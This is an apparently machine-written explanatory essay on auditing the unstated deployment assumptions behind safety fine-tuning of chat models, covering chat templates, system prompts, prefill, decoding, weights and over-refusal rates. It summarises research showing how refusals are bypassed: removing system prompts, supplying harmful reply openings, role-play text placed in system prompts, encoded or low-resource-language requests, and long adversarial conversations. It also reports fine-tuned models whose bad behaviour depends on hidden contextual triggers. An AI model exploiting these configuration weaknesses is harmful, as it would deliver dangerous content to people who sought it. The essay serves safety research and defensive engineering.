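# Auditing the unstated deployment assumptions built into safety fine-tuning

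## Background: how a chat model is trained to refuse and how it is run

A chat model answers written messages using a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict how a text continues. Safety fine-tuning is the part of training in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic teach their chat models to decline certain requests, like requests for help with malware or poisons. The companies do this training, and test the result before release, under specific conditions, with a set message format, set instructions before the messages, and a set method of picking words. After release, other people run the same model under their own conditions. Auditing the deployment assumptions of safety fine-tuning means finding out which of the original conditions the refusals depend on.

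### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens: whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters, each with a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The program that cuts text into tokens merges strings that often occur together, so a common English word and the space before it usually form one token. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a script that exploits software flaws, written in the format that Falcon, a freely downloadable model, expects. The result is 19 tokens long, of which 13 are the words of the request and six are the labels for user and assistant, with their colons and line breaks.

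The model takes a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(· | x₁, …, xₙ). Software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a maximum length (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *ChatBug*). For the token after Falcon's nineteen tokens, Lin and colleagues list three candidates: a line break (64.7%), the word "This" (19.7%) and a third token (15.6%).

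The model produces refusals through the same loop. When it writes "I can't help with that", those tokens were more probable after the text so far than the opening of a real answer. The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and even a small chat model has billions of them.

### How training produces refusals

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on a vast amount of text, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. This produces a base model, which continues any text the way similar texts tend to continue. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions.

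Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set. In the supervised kind, people or other models write good replies to sample requests, and for harmful requests the good reply is usually a refusal. For a request x and a model reply y of m tokens, training reduces the loss

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, m.

Fine-tuning makes each token of the written reply more probable, given the request and the part of the reply before it. With enough examples, the model also becomes likely to refuse harmful requests that were not in the training set.

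The other main kind uses comparisons, in which a rater sees two replies to the same request and chooses the better one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists this "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a second network, the reward model r, to these choices. A common form sets the probability that raters prefer reply a to reply b at 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))), so a larger gap in reward means a higher probability that raters prefer the higher-scoring reply. The chat model then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Other methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. If raters prefer refusals to harmful requests and real help with harmless ones,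 training on their choices makes the model more likely to respond in those ways.

Either way, the training changes the model's weights. The finished model contains no list of banned topics for software to check before replying. A company can add such checks around the model, and many do. Anthropic, for example, sells one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and puts stricter biology and cybersecurity filters around Fable. These filters can stop a harmful answer even when the model would give one, but they are separate from the weights, so a person who downloads a model's weights can run the model without any filters.

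### One request, from the user's message to the reply

When a user asks a chat model for the same script to exploit software flaws, the request goes through several steps before the model responds. Who controls each step depends on how the user reaches the model. Some people use a consumer app such as claude.ai. Programmers use a developer interface, or API, through which their own software sends requests to the company's servers. Models available only in these two ways are called closed models. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

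Software first wraps the request in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who is speaking. Jiang and colleagues write a single user message in this form as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂,

where ⊕ joins sequences of tokens. Here b opens a turn, r₁ is the label for the user, m is the message, e closes the turn, and the last two parts open a new turn with the label for the assistant. Those last two matter more than they seem to. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company behind a widely used library for running open models, warns that without them a model may simply carry on writing the user's message. A chat model, for all its manners, is still continuing a sequence.

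Developers also use the template in fine-tuning, so nearly every refusal a model learned from came in that format. Templates differ even between closely related models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different special tokens, and Hugging Face expects "drastically worse performance" from either with the wrong ones. Users of closed models don't have to deal with this, because the company's servers apply the template. Anyone running downloaded weights has to apply the correct template themselves, which in 2024 could take guesswork. Only four of the eight open models that Lin and colleagues studied came with a paper that described the template used in fine-tuning.

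The user's request usually comes after a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or the company that runs the service. The user normally does not see it. Anthropic puts one at the start of every conversation in its apps and revises it from time to time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these revisions do not apply to the API, where programmers write their own system prompt or leave it out. On the same page, Anthropic publishes one core version for each current model, which is used in some chats with web search off. Other chats run on unpublished versions, so a single app can have several system prompts in use on the same day.

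The earlier turns of the conversation come after the system prompt. The model keeps no memory between replies, so software has to supply the conversation again each time. In the API, the programmer's software often does this, and OpenAI's reference page describes the input as a list of the messages so far. Whoever assembles that list can also change it, and one ordinary reason is to shorten it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists compaction as an API feature, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the model can keep working.

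Providers have begun to limit such edits. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning to the programmer in sealed "thinking blocks". If the programmer sends these blocks back after changing the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, the server by default rejects the request with an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. This check does not cover a history sent without thinking blocks.

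A programmer may also want to supply the first words of the reply, which is called prefill. Its everyday use is harmless. For example, if the reply already starts with the opening bracket of a data format, the model tends to stick to that format. Hugging Face's library supports prefill for any model run from downloaded weights, but Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a programmer tries it.

The whole sequence now goes through the weights, which give probabilities for the next token, and decoding chooses a token from them. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. One adjustment, temperature (τ), raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 0.5, Falcon's three candidates would move from 64.7%, 19.7% and 15.6% to about 87%, 8% and 5%. Two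 other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities reach a total of p.

Until recently, programmers could set temperature and top-p freely on most models, but on the strongest closed models they mostly no longer can. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifies that Amazon's cloud service accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.99 for that model, though either can be omitted. OpenAI tells programmers to remove both settings unless they turn reasoning off, which the cheaper GPT-6 Luna allows but GPT-6 Astra does not.

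| Component | Consumer app | Developer interface | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Company sets it | Company sets it | User can replace it or leave it out |
| System prompt | Company writes it | Programmer writes it or leaves it out | User writes it or leaves it out |
| History | User adds messages; company's software stores or shortens them | Programmer sends it, subject to the provider's checks | User can write any turn, including the model's |
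| Decoding | Company sets it | Company on the newest top models, programmer on some others | User picks settings and software |
| Weights | Company | Company | User can retrain or compress them |

### Configurations and rates

Five components, then, shape the reply to a given request. Together they form a deployment configuration,

c = (template, history, system prompt, decoding, weights).

Decoding here includes the serving software that runs the model, and history includes any prefill, since both a prefill and an earlier turn are text that is already in place when the model starts to write. The reference configuration c₀ is the one under which the developer trained the model for safety and tested it. For a fixed set of N harmful requests q₁, …, q_N, the harmful-answer rate is

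R(c) = (1/N) · Σ Pr(the reply to qᵢ under c is harmful).

Because a chat model's responses are sampled, it may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. Testers therefore treat refusal as a probability, which they estimate by running each request once or several times.

In an invented example, a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests under c₀. The model declines 90, answers 7 safely (with general advice on protecting software, say) and gives 3 harmful answers. The refusal rate is 90% and R(c₀) is 3%. They don't add up to 100% because the 7 safe answers count toward neither. The tester also sends 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and the model declines 4, an over-refusal rate of 4%. This rate should be reported with the other two because a model that declined everything would have a perfect R of 0%. Removing the system prompt gives a new configuration, c₁, under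 which the model declines 70 of the harmful requests, answers 12 safely and gives 18 harmful answers, so R(c₁) is 18%. If someone removed the prompt to get those harmful answers, researchers would call the same 18% an attack success rate, which Jiang and colleagues define as the number of harmful responses divided by the number of queries.

How testers recognise a harmful answer can matter as much as the configuration. A simple method searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and counts every reply without one as harmful. In the example, this method would give 10% under c₀, where the true figure is 3%. Jiang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Pro on 520 plain harmful requests and graded the replies both by phrase matching and with a second model trained to judge harmfulness. Phrase matching counted 10.2% of the replies as harmful, and the judge model counted 2.1%. Comparing R(c₀) with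 R(c₁) therefore means little unless testers grade both in the same way.

A release test therefore measures R(c₀), or R at a few configurations that the developer chose. Testers can even choose c₀ without noticing. In lm-evaluation-harness, an open tool for testing models, the tester has to turn on the chat template, as the tool's *Chat Templates* describes. A tester who forgets to do this measures a chat model in a format that its users will rarely encounter.

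Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 show how much R can change while the weights stay the same. The company sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, one at a time, on the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai with a nearly final one. It left out its production filters in both cases. The share of harmless responses was 94.67% on the API and 99.53% on claude.ai, so R fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven. Over-refusal rose from 0% on the API to 0.34% on claude.ai. The higher R is less alarming because Anthropic grades strictly: many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use, for instance, but still gave too much practical detail. Still, the gap between the configurations is far larger than the margins of error, and Anthropic urges API developers to add safety instructions to their own system prompts. Neither figure measures R under the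 prompts those developers actually write.

The company's own system prompt does not always help either. An October model report (Anthropic, 2026) gives results for long conversations in which a simulated user tries to get election misinformation or similar material out of the model. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 93% of these conversations on the API but only 87% on claude.ai. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, did so in 99% on the API and 98% on claude.ai.

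Users' requests arrive under a mixture of configurations. If π(c) is the share that arrives under c, the average harmful-answer rate is Σ π(c) · R(c), which equals R(c₀) only if the rates don't differ between configurations or the differences happen to cancel out. There are reasons to expect differences, mainly that training uses inputs in a limited range of forms, but the average can hide them. In the invented example, if 95% of requests arrive under c₀ and 5% under c₁, the average is 3.75%, only slightly above the tested 3%. However, a person who wants harmful answers and can choose the configuration will choose c₁ and get them 18% of the time.

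## What counts as an unstated deployment assumption

In the invented example, removing the system prompt raised the harmful-answer rate from 3% to 18%, so the refusals depended partly on that prompt. A condition of this kind is a deployment assumption if it meets three tests:

1. The developer held the condition fixed in safety training and testing.
2. The condition can differ in use.
3. The model becomes less safe when it does.

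The assumption is unstated if it also meets a fourth:

4. The developer has not written the condition down, tested the model without it, or enforced it.

Developers can usually tell from their own records and product documentation whether a condition was fixed and whether it can differ in use. Testing whether it affects safety requires an experiment. The tester keeps the requests the same, changes one component of c₀ to get c, and checks whether R(c) exceeds R(c₀) by more than chance would explain and by more than a margin δ that the developer considers important. With 100 requests, a rise from 3 harmful answers to 4 could easily be chance, but a rise from 3 to 18 would be hard to dismiss. Until someone runs this test, the condition is only a candidate for an unstated deployment assumption.

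A developer can hold a condition fixed in most of its tests and still run some without it. For example, it might run all its release tests with one system prompt and then repeat a few with no prompt. Most of its evidence would still come from one configuration, but the developer would know roughly how much the results depend on the prompt.

Writing an assumption down, testing it and enforcing it protect users to different degrees. Claude Fable 5.2's block on prefill, for example, enforces a condition for everyone who uses the API. Anthropic's advice that API developers add safety instructions only helps if they follow it. An unpublished test helps nobody outside the company until the company acts on the result. To count as stating the assumption, a statement also has to be about safety. Hugging Face warns that the wrong chat template makes a model perform much worse, but a reader could not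 tell from this whether the model would also refuse less.

### Threat models, distribution shift and intended use

A threat model describes who might attack a system and with what access. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) considers an attacker who can only type into a chat interface and cannot see the weights, change the system prompt or alter the message history. Anything a threat model rules out is worth checking as a possible deployment assumption, because the results don't cover it. An assumption can also fail without an attacker, such as when a hobbyist runs a downloaded model with the wrong chat template.

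Security engineers also use the word "assumption" for beliefs about how a producer created a model. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) argues that the makers of two products containing the same pre-trained model can therefore share these security assumptions, as long as the justification is up to date. Deployment assumptions concern how people run the model, so one product can meet them while the other doesn't.

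Distribution shift means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It includes new slang, new topics and recent news, most of which have no effect on refusals. It leaves out some changes that matter here, such as compressing a model's weights or changing its decoding settings, which can change the replies even when the inputs stay the same.

Intended use, meaning the purposes and users the developer has in mind, is also different from a deployment assumption. A programmer who calls Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt is using it in a way Anthropic allows, yet in Anthropic's test the model gave far more harmful answers that way than on claude.ai. Someone who asks for malware on claude.ai violates the intended use, but every condition of the reference configuration still holds.

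### What is asked and how the model is run

Most research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, changes the request. Wei and colleagues rewrote 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the models' replies by hand. They kept the configuration fixed, with temperature 0 and, for the OpenAI models, the system prompt that OpenAI suggested. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3% of the original requests, and Claude v1.3 gave none.

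They proposed two reasons why rewriting works. One is competing objectives, which arise because the developer trains the model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and some requests make these aims conflict. Adding instructions about the form of the reply raised the harmful-answer rate to 25% for GPT-4 and 16% for Claude. When the researchers reversed those instructions, the rate was 0% for both, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence.

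The other reason is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests written in a form in which it never learned to refuse. Encoding the requests and replies raised the rate of harmful answers to 34% for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude. The older, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers only 3% of the time, mainly because it couldn't understand the encoding. Its replies were unclear 91% of the time.

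In the notation R(c), these experiments vary the requests q but hold c fixed, so they don't test deployment assumptions. The two explanations can still apply when c changes. Safety training may not have covered an unfamiliar chat template, and a prefill can make the model's tendency to continue text conflict with its tendency to refuse.

One comparison in the study does change c. When Wei and colleagues placed a role-play text from a public website in the user's message, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers. When they placed it in the system prompt, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the requests. They note that the system prompt version falls outside their threat model. The figures come from 2023 models and are no guide to current ones, but the comparison shows that the position of a text matters as well as its wording.

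### Hard cases

Role-play is fairly easy to classify by where it appears. If it is in the user's message, it is part of the request, and a failure is a weakness in the safety training rather than a broken deployment assumption. If a deployer writes it into the system prompt, the configuration has changed. Training a model to resist one may do little against the other. Claude v1.3 refused all the role-play requests, probably because Anthropic had trained it to, and it even refused a harmless control request in the same format. Wei and colleagues could not test Claude v1.3 with the role-play text in a system prompt, because the model had no equivalent of one.

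A request in a rare language is harder to classify. The language is part of the request, so a user who writes in Somali has not changed the configuration. But developers usually do safety training and testing in English first, and the result can look much like a broken assumption. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) covers 23 languages and reports that models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with little training text, while they still answer harmless ones. The models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless requests well, with a score above 0.85 in most languages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The information needed to refuse was therefore present in the models, but it often did not lead to a refusal.

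Results from other studies are less uniform. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares English and Somali versions of the same harmful requests on four open-weight models. Three of them mostly gave unclear replies in Somali, such as off-topic or incoherent text, so a lower refusal rate there does not imply more harmful answers. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats an older multilingual test with 13 models from 2025 and 2026 in ten languages. For all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between languages with much and little training text was within ±1%. Language is therefore worth checking on a small open model but less likely to be a problem on a leading closed one. If a company launches a Somali app with a Somali system prompt, the configuration does change, and the definition applies directly.

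Conversation length is part of the configuration, because it changes the history. Safety tests often use a single message, while real conversations can run to hundreds. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google on two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pushing for the harmful answer. A separate classifier judged 85–100% of the first replies safe, falling to 38–61% after six replies and 15–44% after 51.

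These numbers combine the effects of a longer conversation and continued pressure from the user. Salmani and Lewis found that as the conversations went on, the classifier judged more of the simulated user's messages safe, even though the model's replies got worse. This suggests that the accumulated history contributes to the decline, but it isn't conclusive, because a message that looks harmless on its own can still pursue the original goal. A cleaner experiment would compare the model's replies to the same final request after a long, harmless history and after no history.

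OpenAI has at least written this assumption down. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explained that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade in long ones. ChatGPT had been public for almost three years by then, and users had not been told of the assumption. It went from unstated to stated without any change to the model. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later announced updates to address risks that emerge over the course of a conversation.

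Tools fit the definition less neatly. A scaffold is software that calls a model repeatedly, often giving it tools or splitting up its work. It changes the configuration by adding text to the system prompt and the history, but it can also rewrite the request. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared six leading models with and without three scaffolds, on tests of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions and one that uses several agents each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, which splits a task among several model calls and combines the results, lowered it by 7.3 points.

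Much of the map-reduce scaffold's effect seems to arise because it usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on, so the models were answering a different question from the one in the test. The average also hid large differences between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower with map-reduce, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, which seems right, although the study measured neither harmful answers nor harmful actions. When a model can send emails or run code, the harm may lie in an action, so anyone applying the safety test would first need to redefine R, which counts harmful replies.

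A third party's compressed copy of a model is an easy case for the definition, since its weights differ from the ones the developer tested. The main question is who should check the copy, and car manufacturers have dealt with a similar question for years.

### Assumptions of use in cars

Few companies that make chips or software for cars know which car their product will end up in. In ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, such a product is called a "safety element out of context". According to the *Best Practice Guideline Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020) from ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, the supplier works from assumptions about the future system. It lists these in a safety manual as "assumptions of use", and its safety claims hold only if the final system satisfies all the applicable ones.

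The integrator, the company that builds the element into a larger system, has to check this. If the system doesn't meet an assumption, either the element is unsuitable or the integrator must add other safety measures. The integrator also has to justify any departure from the manual. The chip maker Microchip says in its documentation that all assumptions of use "shall be verified and fulfilled by the System Integrator", where "shall" means the requirement is binding.

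The supplier can't do this job alone. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012) explains that an assessor can judge functional safety only for the complete vehicle function, such as an airbag system with its sensors and firing circuits. An assessment at the supplier's premises has a limited scope and contributes to the manufacturer's final one. A written agreement between customer and supplier sets out what each will make available and review.

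Chat models are in much the same position as these elements, because their developers often don't know what system prompt or software other people will use.

### Strong and weak contracts

Engineers can write assumptions of use more precisely as safety contracts. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues developed this method in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* because they found that ISO 26262 calls for engineers to state and check such assumptions but gives little guidance on how. A contract is a pair ⟨A, G⟩, meaning that if the component's surroundings satisfy the assumptions A, the component behaves as the guarantee G describes.

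A strong contract has to hold in every system that uses the component. A weak contract ⟨B, H⟩ covers extra behaviour that only some systems need, and its guarantee H applies only when the system satisfies both B and the strong contract's assumption A. One example is software that moves the lifting arm of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle, to a preset position. One of its strong contracts requires the integrator to set a speed limit of at most 20 km/h, and guarantees that the software switches itself off above that limit. The limit is 20 km/h for a very large loader and 10 km/h for a small one with a faster arm.

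A weak contract guarantees that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians of the preset position. It assumes an angle sensor accurate to 0.02 radians, an arm that deviates by at most 0.01, and a stored position with no error. The software's command can add an error of up to 0.01, for a maximum total of 0.04. The small loader works in public places and needs this precision, so its designers gave it a better sensor and a check on the stored position. The large loader works on closed sites where an imprecise stop is not a hazard, so its designers did not make it meet the weak contract.

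For a chat model, the guarantee would be an upper limit on the harmful-answer rate: R(c) ≤ ε for every configuration c that satisfies A. Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 provide a rough example. A strong contract might assume only that the model runs on Anthropic's own servers and set ε at about 5.3%, the rate measured without a system prompt. A weak contract might also assume the claude.ai prompt and set ε at about 0.5%.

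The strong contract would be premature, however, because some programmers will write prompts that raise the rate above its level with no prompt. Even a company's own prompt can make a model do worse, as happened with Claude Haiku 4.5 in long conversations. The loader's engineers can test a speed limit at both ends of its range, but system prompts have no such range, so a developer would have to rely on a sample of prompts or restrict what programmers can write.

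Engineers have started to adapt contracts to this kind of uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that a single failure probability is rarely adequate for a machine-learning component, because its performance depends so much on the situation. They divide the conditions of use into situations, give each component assumptions and probabilistic guarantees for each situation, and update these with data from the field. For a chat model, this would mean a separate R for each configuration instead of one average.

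Contracts can also omit assumptions. In a longer version of their paper, Šljivo and colleagues describe two related contracts about timing, only one of which includes the settings of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. They recommend that engineers re-examine the incomplete contract and add the missing assumption. In this conventional software example, engineers could find the unstated assumption by comparing two documents, but a chat model's developer has no second document that shows which features of the training format the refusals depend on.

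### Downloaded weights and the missing integrator

The main objection to the analogy is that the car industry relies on an accountable integrator, and downloaded weights often have none. ISO 26262 is not a law, as ZVEI points out, but most contracts with electronics suppliers require it. Under German law, a manufacturer that can't show it used state-of-the-art methods may also have to pay for damage its product causes. A person who downloads a model to a laptop has usually signed no such contract and has no customer to answer to.

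Some open models do have something like an integrator. *SomaliBench Eval* notes that people run small models with local tools, but companies also bundle them into apps or offer them as a hosted service. Such a company could check its deployment against a list of assumptions. Developers have begun to provide parts of such a list. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on an open-weight model for Indian languages, advises deployers to run safety tests in the language and field they will use, and to log the template, decoding settings and quantization. But the log is meant to help investigate incidents, and the advice does not cover how much safety would change if a deployer used a different template.

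Malicious intent makes the problem harder. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and its users can assume that the integrator wants the brakes to work. Someone who downloads a model to get harmful answers has a reason to break an assumption of use, and would learn from a safety manual which one to try.

The developer still needs to identify the assumptions for downloaded weights, even though the objection is right that nobody will reliably verify them. In the car industry, when an assumption is unmet, the integrator must either reject the element or add protection. With downloaded weights, the developer is the last party certain to face that choice, and faces it only before release. It can make the refusals depend less on the condition, keep the weights closed so that its own servers enforce the condition, or release the model and plan for the R(c) it measured with the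 assumption broken, since the rate under c₀ describes only the users who happen to keep the original conditions.

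## Why refusals come to depend on training conditions

No developer sets out to make refusals depend on a chat template or a system prompt. The dependence can arise anyway, and the argument for this has three premises:

1. Training constrains a model's behaviour only in the conditions it samples.
2. If a condition never varies in training, nothing in the data separates it from a cause of refusal.
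3. Optimization, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce the loss, takes whatever cheap solution fits the data.

This means that refusals can depend on the training condition, but not that they must. Several solutions may fit the data equally well, and in some of them the model refuses harmful requests regardless of the template.

### A toy model with two identical features

A logistic classifier, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, is enough to show the effect. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let t be 1 if the chat template is present and 0 if it isn't. The classifier refuses with probability

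p = σ(−3 + w₁·h + w₂·h·t), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weight w₁ applies to the feature "harmful", and w₂ to the feature "harmful and template present". The template alone would not help the classifier identify harmful requests, because harmless requests come with it too. The bias is fixed at −3, so the classifier refuses about 5% of harmless requests.

Suppose every training example has the template, and about 95% of the harmful requests are paired with a refusal. Since t is always 1, the two features have the same value in every example, and the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. It is lowest when w₁ + w₂ = 6, because σ(3) is about 95%. Both w₁ = 6, w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 0, w₂ = 6 reach this minimum.

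Gradient descent reaches the point on that line where both weights are 3. The weights start at zero, and each harmful example changes both by the same amount, η(y − p), where η is the step size and y is 1 if the correct reply is a refusal and 0 if not. The trained classifier refuses 95% of harmful requests that have the template. Without the template, the second feature drops to 0, so the weighted sum is −3 + 3 = 0 and the classifier refuses only 50%.

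The even split comes from giving both features the same size. If the second feature has the value 1/3 instead of 1 when it is present, gradient descent relies on it less, and if it has the value 3, gradient descent relies on it far more:

| Training set-up | w₁ | w₂ | Refusal with template | Refusal without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template always present, features equal in size | 3 | 3 | 95% | 50% |
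| Template always present, second feature a third as large | 5.4 | 1.8 | 95% | 92% |
| Template always present, second feature three times as large | 0.6 | 1.8 | 95% | 8% |
| Template missing from some examples | 6 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

A tester who always applies the template would get 95% in every row. In a real network, pretraining and the network's design determine how strongly each feature registers, and nobody knows those strengths beforehand. Training on examples with and without the template removes the ambiguity, because only weights of 6 and 0 fit both.

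### How well the premises hold

Training directly constrains behaviour only in the conditions it samples, almost by definition. The loss is a sum over training examples, so if every example uses a template, no term penalizes a harmful answer given without one. But since the same weights produce the replies in every condition, training in one condition also changes behaviour in others. Refusals may carry over to prompts without a template, though training does not guarantee it.

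Some conditions are also hard to sample even if a developer thinks of them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) gives the example of a reply that starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. People who write model replies for supervised fine-tuning have no reason to write one. In RLHF the model writes the replies itself, but once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has almost nothing to penalize. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on 256 artificial examples of such replies, its harmful-answer rate after a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%.

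Researchers can test whether a condition held constant during training becomes a trigger by fine-tuning a model under a fixed prompt and then changing the prompt. The clearest tests concern bad behaviour, not refusals. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model on an unwanted trait under a prompt that calls for the trait, so that the model shows less of it when the prompt is removed. The paper suggests that the model may learn to express the trait only when a contextual trigger is present.

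*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model under a default prompt and three others containing cues that resembled the training prompt. Before fine-tuning on risky advice, the model misbehaved at the same low rate under all four, 0.00 on one set of questions and 0.02 on another. After fine-tuning, every cue raised the rate. Because the cues had no effect before fine-tuning, the dependence on them must have come from the fine-tuning. The dependence was also crude, since prompts that negated the cue or replaced its key word with an English synonym often still brought out the bad behaviour, though this varied a lot between training runs.

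These results support the second premise, with two qualifications. First, *Inoculation Prompting* found that only prompts whose meaning suited the trait were effective, and a chat template has no obvious meaning that suits refusal. A model may therefore not come to depend on a constant condition that it does not already associate with the behaviour. Second, the source of the training replies can matter. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on bad security advice that the user had asked for as teaching material. When the model itself had written the training replies, the resulting bad behaviour no longer depended on the teaching context. Here a constant condition did not produce dependence, though this result comes from one model and a narrow kind of data.

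Research on safeguard models, the separate classifiers that companies use to filter requests, supports the third premise, about shortcut solutions. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that these classifiers relied on keywords and that their performance dropped sharply when the distribution of keywords changed. Reducing this reliance wasn't enough to make the classifiers robust, because they also had to learn the features their developers intended. For chat models, the best-known evidence concerns the opening words of the reply.

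### Shallow safety alignment

Refusals tend to begin the same way. On 330 harmful requests, Qi and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They suspected that safety training had changed little beyond these openings, which they called shallow safety alignment.

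In the extreme case, training can stop a model from producing a harmful answer by changing only the probability of its first token. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of that token times the probability of the rest given that token. If the first factor is zero, the product is zero, even if the model would be certain to continue the answer once it had begun. This would meet the training objective, and a normal test would find no harmful answers.

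To see where the training had acted, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model on the same harmful answers, token by token. At position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Dₖ = Σ p_chat(v) · log[p_chat(v) / p_base(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary,

with both probabilities conditioned on the request and the answer so far. If the two models give identical probabilities, Dₖ is 0. With a vocabulary of just two tokens, and a chat model that gives the refusal token 95% where the base model gives it 5%, Dₖ is about 2.65. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Deep into a harmful answer, the chat model predicted nearly the same next tokens as a model with no safety training.

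They then tried the reverse, supplying the base model with the opening of a refusal and letting it continue:

| Model | No opening supplied | "I apologize, but I cannot" | Other refusal openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base | 68.6% harmful | 2.1% | 5.4–16.4% |
| Gemma-7B base | 85.4% harmful | 1.0% | 2.7–14.1% |

The corresponding chat models gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time with no opening supplied. A few opening words were enough to make a base model look nearly as safe as a chat model. Pretraining text contains many refusals, and people who begin by refusing usually go on refusing.

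The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because chat models are also fine-tuned for other things, such as helpfulness and format. Some of the divergence at the start of a reply may therefore have nothing to do with safety. The experiment with supplied openings doesn't have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that a shortcut exists, but it shows less about how much the chat models used that shortcut.

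*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a later explanation for the pattern, starting from the observation that a base model already continues a refusal well once it has begun. The training signal on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so a token predicted with 99% confidence contributes almost nothing to training. The paper proves that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is smaller than C·√(2ε) at the start of training, where C is a constant. With ε = 0.02, the bound is a fifth of C. Learning then happens mostly at the tokens that start the refusal.

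In practice the effect is weaker than in the proof. On 256 harmful requests, the average probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off well below 1. Lyu and colleagues consider values around 0.5 high for ordinary language, because the same thing can be phrased in many ways, and they take the measurements as support for a weaker version of their assumption. At 0.5 the signal is still half of its maximum, so this mechanism alone can't explain why the model would learn almost nothing from later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds another possible reason: early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

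Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth is not the whole problem, because harmful text inserted partway through a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful.

Other training methods don't produce the shallow pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high at later tokens on harmful requests and low on ordinary ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request before making a decision. The divergence spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The three safest models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, were also reasoning models, although the study warns against letting users set the opening of a reply.

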